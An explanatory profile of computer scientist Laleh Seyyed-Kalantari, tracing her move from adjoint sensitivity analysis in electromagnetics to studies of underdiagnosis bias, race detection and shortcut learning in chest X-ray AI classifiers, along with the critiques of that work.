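# Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari: career and research on fairness in AI

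## From electrical engineering to the first chest X-ray study (to 2020)

Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari is a computer scientist at York University in Toronto who studies whether artificial intelligence (AI) works equally well for different groups of people. In her best-known work, from 2021, she and her co-authors found that software for reading chest X-rays wrongly labels patients from some groups as healthy more often than patients from others. She has since turned to how language models, the systems behind chatbots, handle dialects and cultures. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) lists her as co-director of a network on dialect bias within the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CIFAR, *Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari*).

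Developers of medical AI usually report a model's performance across all patients, and a good average can hide poor results for some groups. Research on fairness in medical AI starts from this gap in testing. Seyyed-Kalantari spent her student years on the physics of electromagnetic waves before turning to this problem.

### Training and doctorate

She studied telecommunications engineering in Iran. According to the author biography in Kalantari and Bakr's *Optical Cloak Design Exploiting Efficient Anisotropic Adjoint Sensitivity Analysis* (2017), she received a bachelor's degree from the Sadjad Institute of Higher Education in Mashhad in 2006 and a master's from the University of Sistan and Baluchestan in Zahedan in 2009. In 2011 she joined the Computational Electromagnetic Laboratory at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, where Mohamed Bakr supervised her doctorate. She won an Ontario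 Graduate Scholarship in 2013, Ontario and Queen Elizabeth II scholarships in 2014, and a Research in Motion Ontario Graduate Scholarship in 2015.

Her thesis, *Modeling and adjoint sensitivity analysis of general anisotropic high frequency structures* (2017), tackles a problem of computing cost. An engineer who designs a device by computer simulates how waves pass through a draft and scores the result with a single number, F. Improving the draft takes the gradient of F, which is the list of how much F would change if each design parameter moved slightly. The conventional method, central finite differences, finds each entry by nudging one parameter up and then down by a small amount δ, with a fresh simulation each time:

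∂F/∂pᵢ ≈ [F(pᵢ + δ) − F(pᵢ − δ)] / 2δ

With N parameters this takes 2N simulations, and they pay for only one round of improvement.

The adjoint variable method gets all the derivatives from the ordinary simulation and at most one more, however many parameters there are. During the ordinary simulation, the program records how a change of material in each small cell of the device would disturb the wave at each moment. The second, adjoint simulation runs backward in time from a source that depends on F, and shows how much a disturbance at each place and moment would affect F. Multiplying the two records and adding up the products gives every derivative. Seyyed-Kalantari contributed a version of the method for general anisotropic materials, whose electrical and magnetic properties differ with direction.

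She applied the method to invisibility cloaks, which are shells that guide waves around an object so that the field beyond it looks as if the object were absent. Here the score measures how much the field at two observation planes differs from the field in an empty channel. In the 2017 article, Kalantari and Bakr wrapped a copper cylinder less than a micrometre wide in a shell of 1,320 cells and optimized the material of each cell separately by computer. Finite differences would have needed 2,640 simulations of about 50 minutes each, or 92.5 days, for a single round. The adjoint method took two simulations and 118 minutes. The finished design cut the visibility score from 1,843 to 273, making the cylinder much harder to detect but not invisible. The cloak was only simulated, though the article discusses how a manufacturer might build such a shell from thin layers.

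This work is closer to machine learning than it looks. Training a neural network also requires the gradient of one score with respect to a very large number of parameters, and backpropagation, the standard way to compute it, uses the same adjoint idea.

### The move to Toronto

In January 2018 the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), a federal funding agency, offered her a postdoctoral fellowship. The offer letter (Villemure, 2018) set a maximum award of $90,000 over 24 months and named the selection committee for electrical engineering. She was also nominated that year for the NSERC and L'Oréal-UNESCO award for women in science.

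Sources differ on the dates of her fellowship. York University's *Dr. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, PhD* gives 2018 in one place and 2018–2020 in another, and dates the postdoctoral post to 2019–2022. Her Vector Institute profile, *Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari*, gives the same dates. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists the fellowship as running from April 2018 to March 2021 and worth $112,500, after a January 2021 amendment changed the amount, dates and host institution. Most likely, she won the award in 2018, initially for two years, took up the post in Toronto in 2019, and stayed on after the fellowship money ended.

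The post was at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an independent not-for-profit for AI research. The institute launched in Toronto in March 2017 with commitments of $135 million over five years from governments and companies. It works closely with universities but grants no degrees. Her supervisor was Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who had joined the University of Toronto in 2018 with a joint appointment in computer science and medicine. Ghassemi's doctoral research had used intensive-care records to predict patient outcomes. According to *Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari*, a profile from T-CAIREM, the university's centre for AI in medicine, she worked in Ghassemi's Healthy ML Lab on diagnosis from medical images.

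Her work in the two fields overlapped for a while. In 2019 she led the team that won the Toronto Health Data Hackathon, and that December, according to York University, she gave an invited talk on adjoint methods at a meeting of the Acoustical Society of America in San Diego. Her first large study of X-ray classifiers appeared soon afterward.

### How to score a classifier

A classifier is a trained model that assigns labels to an input. Here the input is an X-ray image and the labels are findings such as "pneumonia" or "fracture". One image can have several labels. For each label, the model returns a number between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a decision threshold above which the number counts as a yes. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

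Suppose 1,000 patients have an X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. If the classifier labels 80 of those 100 as having pneumonia, its true-positive rate (TPR) is 0.80 and its false-negative rate (FNR), the share of true cases it misses, is 0.20. These two rates always add up to 1. If it also labels 90 of the 900 patients without pneumonia as having it, its false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.10.

If 60 of the 100 pneumonia patients are men and 40 are women, the classifier might find 54 of the men and 26 of the women. The overall TPR would still be 0.80, but it would be 0.90 for men and 0.65 for women, a difference the overall figure doesn't show.

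### CheXclusion

In *CheXclusion* (2020), Seyyed-Kalantari, McDermott and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in chest X-ray classifiers, and believed they were the first to do so. They released a preprint in March 2020 and a substantially revised version in October. They credited the NSERC fellowship in the acknowledgments.

At the time, several groups had reported classifiers that performed as well as radiologists, and some hospitals were already trying such tools on patients with COVID-19. Researchers trained these models on a few large public image collections, so a flaw in those collections could spread to many models. The team used three of these collections.

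| Collection | Images | Patients | Female | Known about each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 371,858 | 65,079 | 47.8% | sex, age; for most images also race and insurance |
| CheXpert | 223,648 | 64,740 | 40.6% | sex, age |
| Chest-Xray8 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 43.5% | sex, age |

The October version added a fourth data set, made by pooling all three into 707,626 images.

On each data set, the team trained a 121-layer DenseNet, an image-recognition network in which each layer receives the output of all earlier layers in its block. Earlier work had achieved its best results on two of the data sets with this design. The team used 80 percent of the data for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for the final test, with no patient in more than one part. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. For each disease, they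 applied one threshold to all patients, chosen to best balance missed cases against false alarms across the whole group.

The team first checked the models' overall performance, because a model could treat groups unequally simply by being weak. They used the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. In the March version, the models' average AUCs ranged from 0.805 to 0.840, and the model trained on Chest-Xray8 came close to the best published model's 0.849.

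The measure of fairness was equality of opportunity: patients who truly have a disease should have the same chance of a correct label whatever group they belong to. For an attribute with two groups, the gap for a given label is a plain difference:

Gap(women) = TPR(women) − TPR(men)

Race, age band and insurance type have more than two groups, so the comparison is with the median, the middle value of all the groups' rates:

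Gap(group) = TPR(group) − median of the TPRs of all groups

A negative gap means the classifier misses a larger share of that group's true cases than of the comparison's. To summarise the gaps for an attribute, the team took the difference between the most and least favoured groups for each label, then averaged these differences across the labels.

In MIMIC-CXR the average distance in the October version was 0.226 for race and 0.100 for insurance. For a typical label, the classifier's detection rate was over 22 percentage points higher in the best-served racial group than in the worst-served one. This difference is large, but very small groups probably inflate it. Native American patients made up 0.28 percent of the collection, or about a hundred images in a test set of 36,421, and only a few of those would show any given disease. Small groups can produce extreme results, as in Chest-Xray8,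 where the distance between two age bands for emphysema was 1.00, meaning that the classifier caught every case in one band and none in another.

The team also counted how often each group was at a disadvantage. Women were disadvantaged more often than men in every data set, and patients on Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes, were the most often disadvantaged insurance group. White patients were the most favoured racial group. In the March version, women had the lower TPR for 10 of 13 diseases in MIMIC-CXR but for only 7 of 13 in CheXpert, about what chance would give. Black patients were the most often disadvantaged racial group in March, on 8 of 13 diseases, but by October it was Hispanic patients, as VentureBeat's *Researchers find evidence of racial, gender, and socioeconomic bias* reported. Each racial group was compared with the median of six groups,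 so about half must fall below it on any disease, and 8 of 13 is not far above that baseline. The evidence that the classifiers served racial groups unequally is therefore stronger than the evidence about which group they served worst.

### Would more patients help?

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested whether such gaps arose because the models were trained on too few examples from some groups. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found a similar link in software that guesses people's occupations, which recognized women better in occupations with more women. For the X-rays, Seyyed-Kalantari's team checked whether each group's TPR gap was more favourable for diseases in which that group made up a larger share of the cases. Only 6 of 33 correlations were statistically significant.

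They concluded that raising a group's share of the patients would not by itself close its gap. In Chest-Xray8, for example, women accounted for 45 percent of the cases each of consolidation, nodules and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), yet their gaps were −0.155, −0.079 and +0.047 respectively. Black patients were the second largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR, at 18 percent, but were the most often disadvantaged in the March version.

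The correlations are weaker evidence than the count suggests. Most of those in the March version were positive, as the simple explanation predicts. Because the team ran so many tests, they set a strict threshold for significance. Each test used only about fourteen labels, so a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.75 to meet that threshold, and a moderate one would have gone undetected. They nonetheless wrote in the abstract of the published version, *CheXclusion* (2021), that the gaps "are not significantly correlated" with a group's share of cases, where they had written "most commonly not" in the preprint. No one tested the explanation directly by adding patients from one group and retraining the model.

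Pooling the collections seemed to help. The combined data gave the smallest gaps for both sex and age. The average gap for sex was 0.045, while in the March version the averages for single collections ranged from 0.062 in CheXpert to 0.190 in Chest-Xray8. The team suggested drawing data from several sources as one way to reduce bias. It is less clear why pooling helped, since the pooled set was both larger and more varied. The collections also share only some disease labels, so the averages may not cover the same diseases. The team could not make the same comparison for race or insurance, because only MIMIC-CXR recorded them.

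The labels are another weakness, because software extracted them from written reports instead of radiologists labelling the images for the study. The team also counted "uncertain" and "not mentioned" as "no". If labelling errors are more common in some groups, part of a measured gap comes from the labels rather than the classifier. The datasets also came from different settings, MIMIC-CXR from an emergency department and Chest-Xray8 from a hospital with more complicated cases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged these limits and did not try to correct the models. They recommended that developers check a classifier's performance for each group before a hospital uses it.

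The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing in 2021. The March preprint also reported how often the classifier labeled ill patients "no finding", a measurement the published abstract no longer mentions. Patients mislabeled this way can go home untreated, and Seyyed-Kalantari made this error the subject of her next study.

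## The underdiagnosis study and its critics (2021–2022)

Seyyed-Kalantari's next study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, written with Zhang and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in December 2021. It reused the image collections from CheXclusion to measure whether a classifier labels ill patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others.

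This error matters most in triage, where a hospital decides which patients to see first. If software mistakes a patient's pneumonia for another lung disease, the patient still sees a doctor, who can use symptoms and other tests to correct it. If the software labels the same patient healthy, the patient moves down the queue and may be treated late or not at all. The team therefore judged underdiagnosis potentially worse than misdiagnosis.

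### Measuring underdiagnosis

The study rests on the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the diseases the classifier looks for. A "positive" result for this label is good news, so a false positive is an ill patient whom the classifier labels healthy. A group's underdiagnosis rate is its false-positive rate for "no finding":

Underdiagnosis rate = P(predicted "no finding" | group, ill)

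The team called the opposite error, withholding "no finding" from a healthy patient, overdiagnosis. Its rate is the FNR of the same label.

They trained the classifiers as in CheXclusion, with five runs for each of the three collections and for the combined set. The classifiers received only the images, not the patient's sex, age, race or insurance.

The team again used one decision threshold for all groups. They chose the value with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of "no finding" labels that are correct against the share of healthy patients who receive that label. They left out groups with 15 or fewer members, as well as patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, because age would have distorted the comparison between insurance types.

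### Which patients the classifiers missed

In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for female patients, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. The study shows the rates in charts, but a later re-run by Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), using the same type of network, gives an idea of their size. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, they set the threshold so that the overall underdiagnosis rate in MIMIC-CXR was 0.20, which gave rates of 0.25 for Black patients, 0.19 for white patients, 0.21 for women and 0.19 for men.

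Patients who belonged to two of these groups were often underdiagnosed at higher rates than those in only one. The classifier underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women, and its rates were highest for under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Under-20s account for only 2.2 percent of the images, so the estimates for them are based on few cases. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates.

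Female and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the combined data. The difference between the sexes in CheXpert was slight, according to the supplement to the study's preprint, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*.

Chest-Xray8, from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was the exception. There the classifier missed disease in men more often than in women, and in patients over 80 more often than in any other age group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pointed to the small sample, since only 37 test images from patients over 80 carried the "no finding" label. The NIH centre also admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, and its collection covers a different list of diseases, so "no finding" doesn't mean quite the same thing there. These explanations are reasonable, but the team did not test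 them. The results for sex and age reversed in one of the three collections, and the findings on race and insurance come from a single Boston hospital.

### Selective error or noise

The team found that groups with a high underdiagnosis rate generally had a low overdiagnosis rate in all the data sets, except among the oldest and youngest patients in the NIH collection. If the classifiers had simply been less accurate on these groups' images, they would have made more errors of both kinds, missing more ill patients and wrongly flagging more healthy ones. The team therefore concluded that the classifiers were selectively underdiagnosing these groups.

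The pattern rules out random error as the main explanation but does not identify the cause. If a classifier gives one group's images somewhat higher "no finding" scores, more of that group's patients, both ill and healthy, will exceed a shared threshold. Underdiagnosis then rises and overdiagnosis falls for that group, even if the classifier separates ill from healthy equally well in every group.

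*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reported signs of this in MIMIC-CXR. Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi, from the original team, also worked on this follow-up. At a fixed threshold, the classifier again underdiagnosed Black patients more often than white patients, but the two groups did not differ significantly in AUC or in calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies.

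### When measures of fairness conflict

The underdiagnosis rate takes the side of the ill patient, who wants to know the chance of being missed. A doctor holding a "no finding" result has a different question: how likely is it that this patient is ill after all? The share of "no finding" labels that are wrong is called the false discovery rate. The two measures can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

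| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 200 |
| Healthy patients | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Ill patients labelled "no finding" | 200 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| Healthy patients labelled "no finding" | 800 (80%) | 1,620 (90%) |
| Share of "no finding" labels that are wrong | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 60 of 1,680 (3.6%) |

An ill patient in group B is more likely to be missed than one in group A. But a "no finding" label is far more trustworthy in group B, because most of its members are healthy to begin with. In general, if *p* is the share of a group who are ill, *u* the underdiagnosis rate and *c* the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, then:

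False discovery rate = *pu* / [*pu* + (1 − *p*)*c*]

If the classifier had the same error rates in both groups, its "no finding" labels would still be less reliable in group A, where 20 percent would be wrong, than in group B, where 2.7 percent would be. To reach 20 percent in B while still correctly labelling 1,620 healthy patients, the classifier would have to mislabel 405 ill patients, but B has only 200. When disease is more common in one group than in another, only a perfect classifier can have the same underdiagnosis, overdiagnosis and false discovery rates in both.

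The real data showed the same conflict. Measured by false discovery rate, the classifiers tended to favour female over male patients and younger over older ones, the reverse of the main result. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable. If a classifier misses more of a group's sick patients because the disease is rarer in that group, those patients are still disadvantaged.

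The team doubted that giving each group its own threshold was a good solution, though they acknowledged that it would easily equalise underdiagnosis. Separate thresholds could create large gaps in overdiagnosis, and the hospital would need to know each patient's group. Small groups offer too little data to set a threshold reliably, and the number of thresholds multiplies with every attribute added. Race is also partly a social category, which the same person may report differently at different times. Equalising both error rates can require deliberately making the classifier worse for some patients, and the team questioned whether that was ethical.

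Changing how the classifier learns has not solved the problem either. Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods meant to make classifiers fairer. Some penalise the classifier during training when its scores for equally ill or equally healthy patients differ by group. A strong enough penalty closed the gaps but made performance worse for every group. Methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than training the classifier on equal numbers of images from each group.

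### The 2022 criticism

In 2022, *Nature Medicine* published two letters criticizing the study. In the first, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker of Imperial College London argued that the study's design could not establish algorithmic underdiagnosis. They said that several different problems in the data could produce the same gaps, and that these problems call for different remedies. They did not suggest that the classifiers were fair.

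Groups can differ in age and in how common disease is. In CheXpert, 7 percent of images from white women over 40 and 9 percent from Black women over 40 carry the "no finding" label. Among women under 40, the figures are 15 and 21 percent. The critics wrote that with differences this large, a single threshold should be expected to produce unequal error rates. The link between what an X-ray shows and the correct label may still be the same for everyone, in which case developers can correct the gaps by rebalancing the data or adjusting thresholds.

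Doctors may also have missed disease more often in some groups, which would make the labels wrong. The same shadow on an X-ray would then be labelled as disease in one group and "no finding" in another. No threshold can correct these errors, and the critics saw relabelling the images as the most effective remedy, perhaps the only one.

Their sharpest criticism was that biased test labels could make an unfair classifier look fair, or a fair one look unfair. The team had split each collection at random, so any bias in the training labels was also present in the test labels. If doctors had overlooked disease in some Black patients and recorded them as healthy, a classifier that repeated the mistake would match the test labels and appear accurate, while one that detected the disease would be marked wrong.

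This argument undermines any simple interpretation of such gaps, but it does not explain the ones the team found. In the example, the fair classifier does not assign "no finding" to patients whose records label them healthy, which counts as overdiagnosis. The groups in question had less overdiagnosis and more underdiagnosis than others, the opposite of what a fair classifier would tend to produce when judged against biased labels.

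Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already conceded part of the criticism in the 2021 article. They wrote that their labels came from clinical records and might contain doctors' biases, that the labelling software could be a large source of bias, and that the disparities probably originated in the data. They still described the result as bias amplification, meaning that the classifier adds to the bias in the records. The critics' objection applies most strongly to this claim, because showing amplification would have required an independent record of who was really ill, and the collections contain none.

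Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues wrote the second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022). Seyyed-Kalantari's team answered both letters in a single reply in the same journal that year.

### Testing the objections

A confounding factor differs between groups and also affects the result, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of race or sex. Age is a clear candidate because Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are on average two to five years younger than white and Asian patients, and the classifiers missed disease more often in younger patients.

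Anatomy could also matter, because breast tissue leaves the lung tissue behind it underexposed on an X-ray. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) investigated how this affects diagnosis by machine learning.

The authors of the first letter tested the role of age and disease rates themselves, joined by Stefan Winzeck. Glocker and colleagues redrew the test sets so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. The underdiagnosis rates before and after were:

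| Test set | White | Asian | Black | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| MIMIC-CXR, rebalanced | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| CheXpert, original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CheXpert, rebalanced | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Rebalancing removed the gap between Black and white patients in CheXpert and most of the gap in MIMIC-CXR. The small gap between women and men in MIMIC-CXR did not change.

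The mix of diseases probably contributed to the original gap. Patients the classifier missed in the 2021 study were less likely than other ill patients to have pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so it seems to be one of the easier conditions to detect. According to the counts in Glocker and colleagues' study, pleural effusion appears in about 38 percent of the abnormal images from white patients in MIMIC-CXR and about 27 percent of those from Black patients.

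The researchers also tested each classifier on the other hospital's images. The gaps hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the make-up of the test set, rather than a bias learned in training, was responsible. This is weaker evidence than the rebalancing result, because both collections come from American hospitals and could contain similar biases.

Rebalancing did not remove every disparity. In MIMIC-CXR, the classifier still missed 20 percent of pleural effusion cases among Black patients and 15 percent among white patients. In CheXpert, it missed 28 and 22 percent, respectively.

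Errors in the labels are a separate problem. A radiologist working with Zhang and colleagues reread 1,200 reports from MIMIC-CXR that the labelling software had marked "no finding", and the software was right about only 64.1 percent of them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. Uneven software errors are therefore unlikely to explain the racial gap. But the radiologist saw only the reports, so the check could not reveal disease that the original doctors had overlooked. It also left out the images labelled as showing disease, which are used to calculate the underdiagnosis rate.

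The critics reproduced the study's central measurement. With one threshold for everyone, classifiers of this type miss ill Black patients more often than ill white patients in MIMIC-CXR. Much of that gap reflects differences between the groups in age and disease, so it is poor evidence that the classifier learned to treat Black patients' X-rays differently. This distinction may matter little to the patients, because the higher miss rate still applies in the population a hospital actually serves. Glocker and colleagues also wrote that such shifts would have important clinical implications.

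### Checks before approval

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues recommended that regulators check medical algorithms for unequal underdiagnosis before approving them, especially those meant for triage. They wanted developers to measure the gaps while building a tool and practitioners to measure them again once it is in use. Because no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness, they also called for research into which fairness measure suits each use, so that policymakers could standardise the checks.

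A regulator can require such checks before the dispute over causes is settled, because developers can report error rates by group whatever produces them. The cause matters when fixing a gap, since one due to patients' ages needs a different repair from one due to doctors' missed diagnoses. The results also suggest that one check before approval is not enough, because the gaps changed with the mix of patients, so a tool that passes at one hospital could fail at another. Many products are affected, as the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

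### Newer models

Unlike the classifiers in the 2021 study, which learned from disease labels, vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with the radiologists' written reports. To diagnose pneumonia, such a model compares the image with two sentences, one stating that the patient has pneumonia and one that the patient doesn't, and picks the closer match. In principle, training without labels could avoid some of the bias that labelling introduces.

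In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues applied the underdiagnosis measure to CheXzero, one such model, using five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero also missed disease more often in women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and even more often in Black women. The underdiagnosis rates of women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups with higher underdiagnosis rates again had lower overdiagnosis rates.

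The study also compared the model with doctors, which the 2021 work did not do. On 666 CheXpert images with correct labels supplied by radiologists, the model detected three conditions about as well as three other radiologists, or better, but its gaps between groups were much larger than theirs. This partly answers the objection about unreliable labels and is more direct evidence that software can treat groups less equally than doctors do. However, the sample is small. If it has the same racial mix as the whole collection, only about 36 images are of Black patients, and fewer still would show any one disease.

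Training without labels did not reliably make the model fairer. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional classifier of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups in MIMIC-CXR, but the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps in the other four collections. Yang and colleagues also found significant differences in disease rates between groups and used a single threshold for each condition, so the critics' questions about causes apply here too.

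One suspected cause is that models pick up a patient's age, sex or race from the image and use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reported in 2024 that models trained only to detect disease encode all three. A model can encode a characteristic without relying on it, as Glocker and colleagues had stressed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction using MIMIC-CXR in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

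## Race in medical images and the move to York University (2021–2025)

The classifiers in the underdiagnosis study received only X-ray images, yet they missed disease more often in some racial groups than in others. This puzzled radiologists, who usually don't know a patient's race when they read an image and can't tell it from the image itself. In Werb's York University profile, *Computer scientist investigates fairness in healthcare and imaging diagnostics*, Seyyed-Kalantari recalled them asking, "How can we be unfair to a patient that we have never seen?" One possible answer was that software could detect race in images where doctors could not.

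Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University in Atlanta, led a study of this possibility. The team released a preprint, *Reading Race*, in July 2021 (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in May 2022 as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). Seyyed-Kalantari was one of its 23 authors. Her position in the list doesn't show how much she contributed, because the preprint listed its authors alphabetically and the article used nearly alphabetical order after the first two names. Her two earlier studies had found some of the disparities that the team set out to explain.

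### Predicting race from images

The team trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. They used nine collections of images, including chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory. They left out Hispanic patients, because the collections recorded ethnicity inconsistently, and groups too small to analyze, such as Native Americans.

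The team scored the networks by AUC, on which guessing would give 0.50. The results for Black patients were:

| Images | AUC, same collection | AUC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 | not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

On chest X-rays, the networks did almost as well with images from hospitals that were not in their training data, so they were not relying mainly on a single hospital's equipment or routines.

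### Explanations the team tested

A network might predict race indirectly, from differences in weight or illness between racial groups. To test this, Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from each factor without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54, and the disease labels at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The networks also predicted race from X-rays labelled "no finding", with an AUC of 0.94 for Black patients.

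Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average. The team dimmed the brightest parts of each X-ray, where bone shows up, and the AUC in MIMIC-CXR was still 0.96. They acknowledged that some bone might have remained visible.

However, when the team trained a network on MIMIC-CXR data in which the racial groups had equal disease rates, the AUC was only 0.75. The article gives this figure in a table but does not discuss it. The drop may partly reflect a smaller training set, since balancing a data set usually means discarding images. Even so, this result is weaker evidence against disease as an explanation than the other test results are.

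The team then degraded the images to find which parts of them carried the information about race. One filter removed fine detail and left broad shapes, and the networks performed well until the images were visibly blurred. Another removed the broad shapes and left fine texture, and the networks still recognized race in images that the radiologists on the team could no longer identify as X-rays. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80. Results were better than chance even when the images were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

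No single part of the chest was responsible. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC for white patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on only one square scored from 0.60 (bottom centre) to 0.88 (top centre).

### The confounding objection

Other researchers suspected that such networks recognize something else that happens to differ between racial groups. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), using heart ultrasound videos from two Californian hospital systems. Their networks predicted sex and age well but race poorly. A network trained at Stanford reached AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 for race on Stanford patients and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles.

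They then altered the training data so that race and sex were correlated. In one version, 80 percent of the white patients were men and 80 percent of the other patients were women. A network can do well on such data by using sex to predict race. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on how closely they tied race to sex or age. At the upper end, the network predicted race about as well as it could predict the confounding sex or age.

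This shows that a high AUC for race can come entirely from confounding, but confounding is a less convincing explanation of the X-ray results. Gichoya and colleagues had already used ordinary statistical models to predict race from each patient's recorded age, sex, disease and body build, and these models scored far below 0.98. The X-ray networks also lost less performance at other hospitals than the ultrasound networks did. Duffy and colleagues wrote that they could not extend their findings to other kinds of image.

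Unrecorded factors could still matter, because fourteen disease labels describe a patient's health crudely and an X-ray may show much more. Gichoya and colleagues accepted that a combination of features might explain part of their result. They also discussed a conflicting study by Jabbour and colleagues, who had reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays, and suggested that the difference might be due to how Jabbour's team had trained its model.

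Duffy and colleagues wanted an explanation partly because readers might take an unexplained ability to detect race as a sign that races are biologically distinct, a belief that has led to mistakes in medicine before.

### Detecting race and using it

The networks described so far were trained on race labels, which a diagnostic classifier never receives. The preprint, but not the published article, includes a test closer to practice. The team trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race from the network's internal calculations. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients, so the disease network had learned information about race without race labels.

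Even this does not show that race affects the diagnosis. Imagine a very simple network that computes two numbers from an X-ray: *a*, which rises with fluid around the lungs, and *b*, which differs between racial groups. Its final layer might combine them like this:

Disease score = 3*a* + 0*b*

A researcher could read the patient's race from *b*, but changing *b* would change the diagnosis only if the weight on *b* were not zero. The preprint's test shows that something like *b* exists, but not how much weight it has. To find that out, researchers would have to change the information about race, leave everything else in place, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

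Gichoya and colleagues acknowledged that they had not established any new disparities in performance, but they wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. Their evidence does not show this, because classifiers can encode race and also make more errors on some groups without the first causing the second. Seyyed-Kalantari was more careful when she told Werb, "We don't know what AI is doing with this information."

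Even if the question stays open, the finding matters for oversight because a radiologist looking at the same image could not tell if a classifier did use race to misdiagnose Black patients. Removing race from the images is impractical because the information is spread so widely that deleting it would ruin them for diagnosis. The team instead recommended that developers check performance separately by race, sex and age, and that image collections include patients' race so that others can do the same.

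### Shortcut learning

A classifier that did rely on race would be an example of shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. Seyyed-Kalantari wrote about this problem with Imon Banerjee, Gichoya and others in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* listed on her Lassonde research page.

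Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. If 80 percent of the portable images show pneumonia and only 10 percent of the others do, a classifier can score well by learning to recognize the machine. It would pass a test on other images from the same hospital, but it would raise many false alarms at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone and miss many cases of pneumonia at one that uses only fixed machines. The ultrasound networks that used sex to predict race relied on the same kind of shortcut.

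Race could serve as a shortcut because the share of healthy patients differs between groups. Suppose that in the training data 30 percent of the images from Black women carry the label "no finding", compared with 22 percent of those from white women. The odds of a "no finding" label are therefore about 1.5 times as high for the Black women:

(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.22 / 0.78) ≈ 1.5

If a classifier that detected race and used these base rates gave an ambiguous X-ray a "no finding" score of 0.50 for a white patient, it would give the same X-ray a score of 0.60 for a Black patient. With a threshold of 0.55, it would call only the Black patient healthy. Using race this way would make the classifier slightly more accurate on average in the training data. It would also produce the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari found in 2021, with more missed disease and fewer false alarms in the same group, though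 her study did not test for this mechanism.

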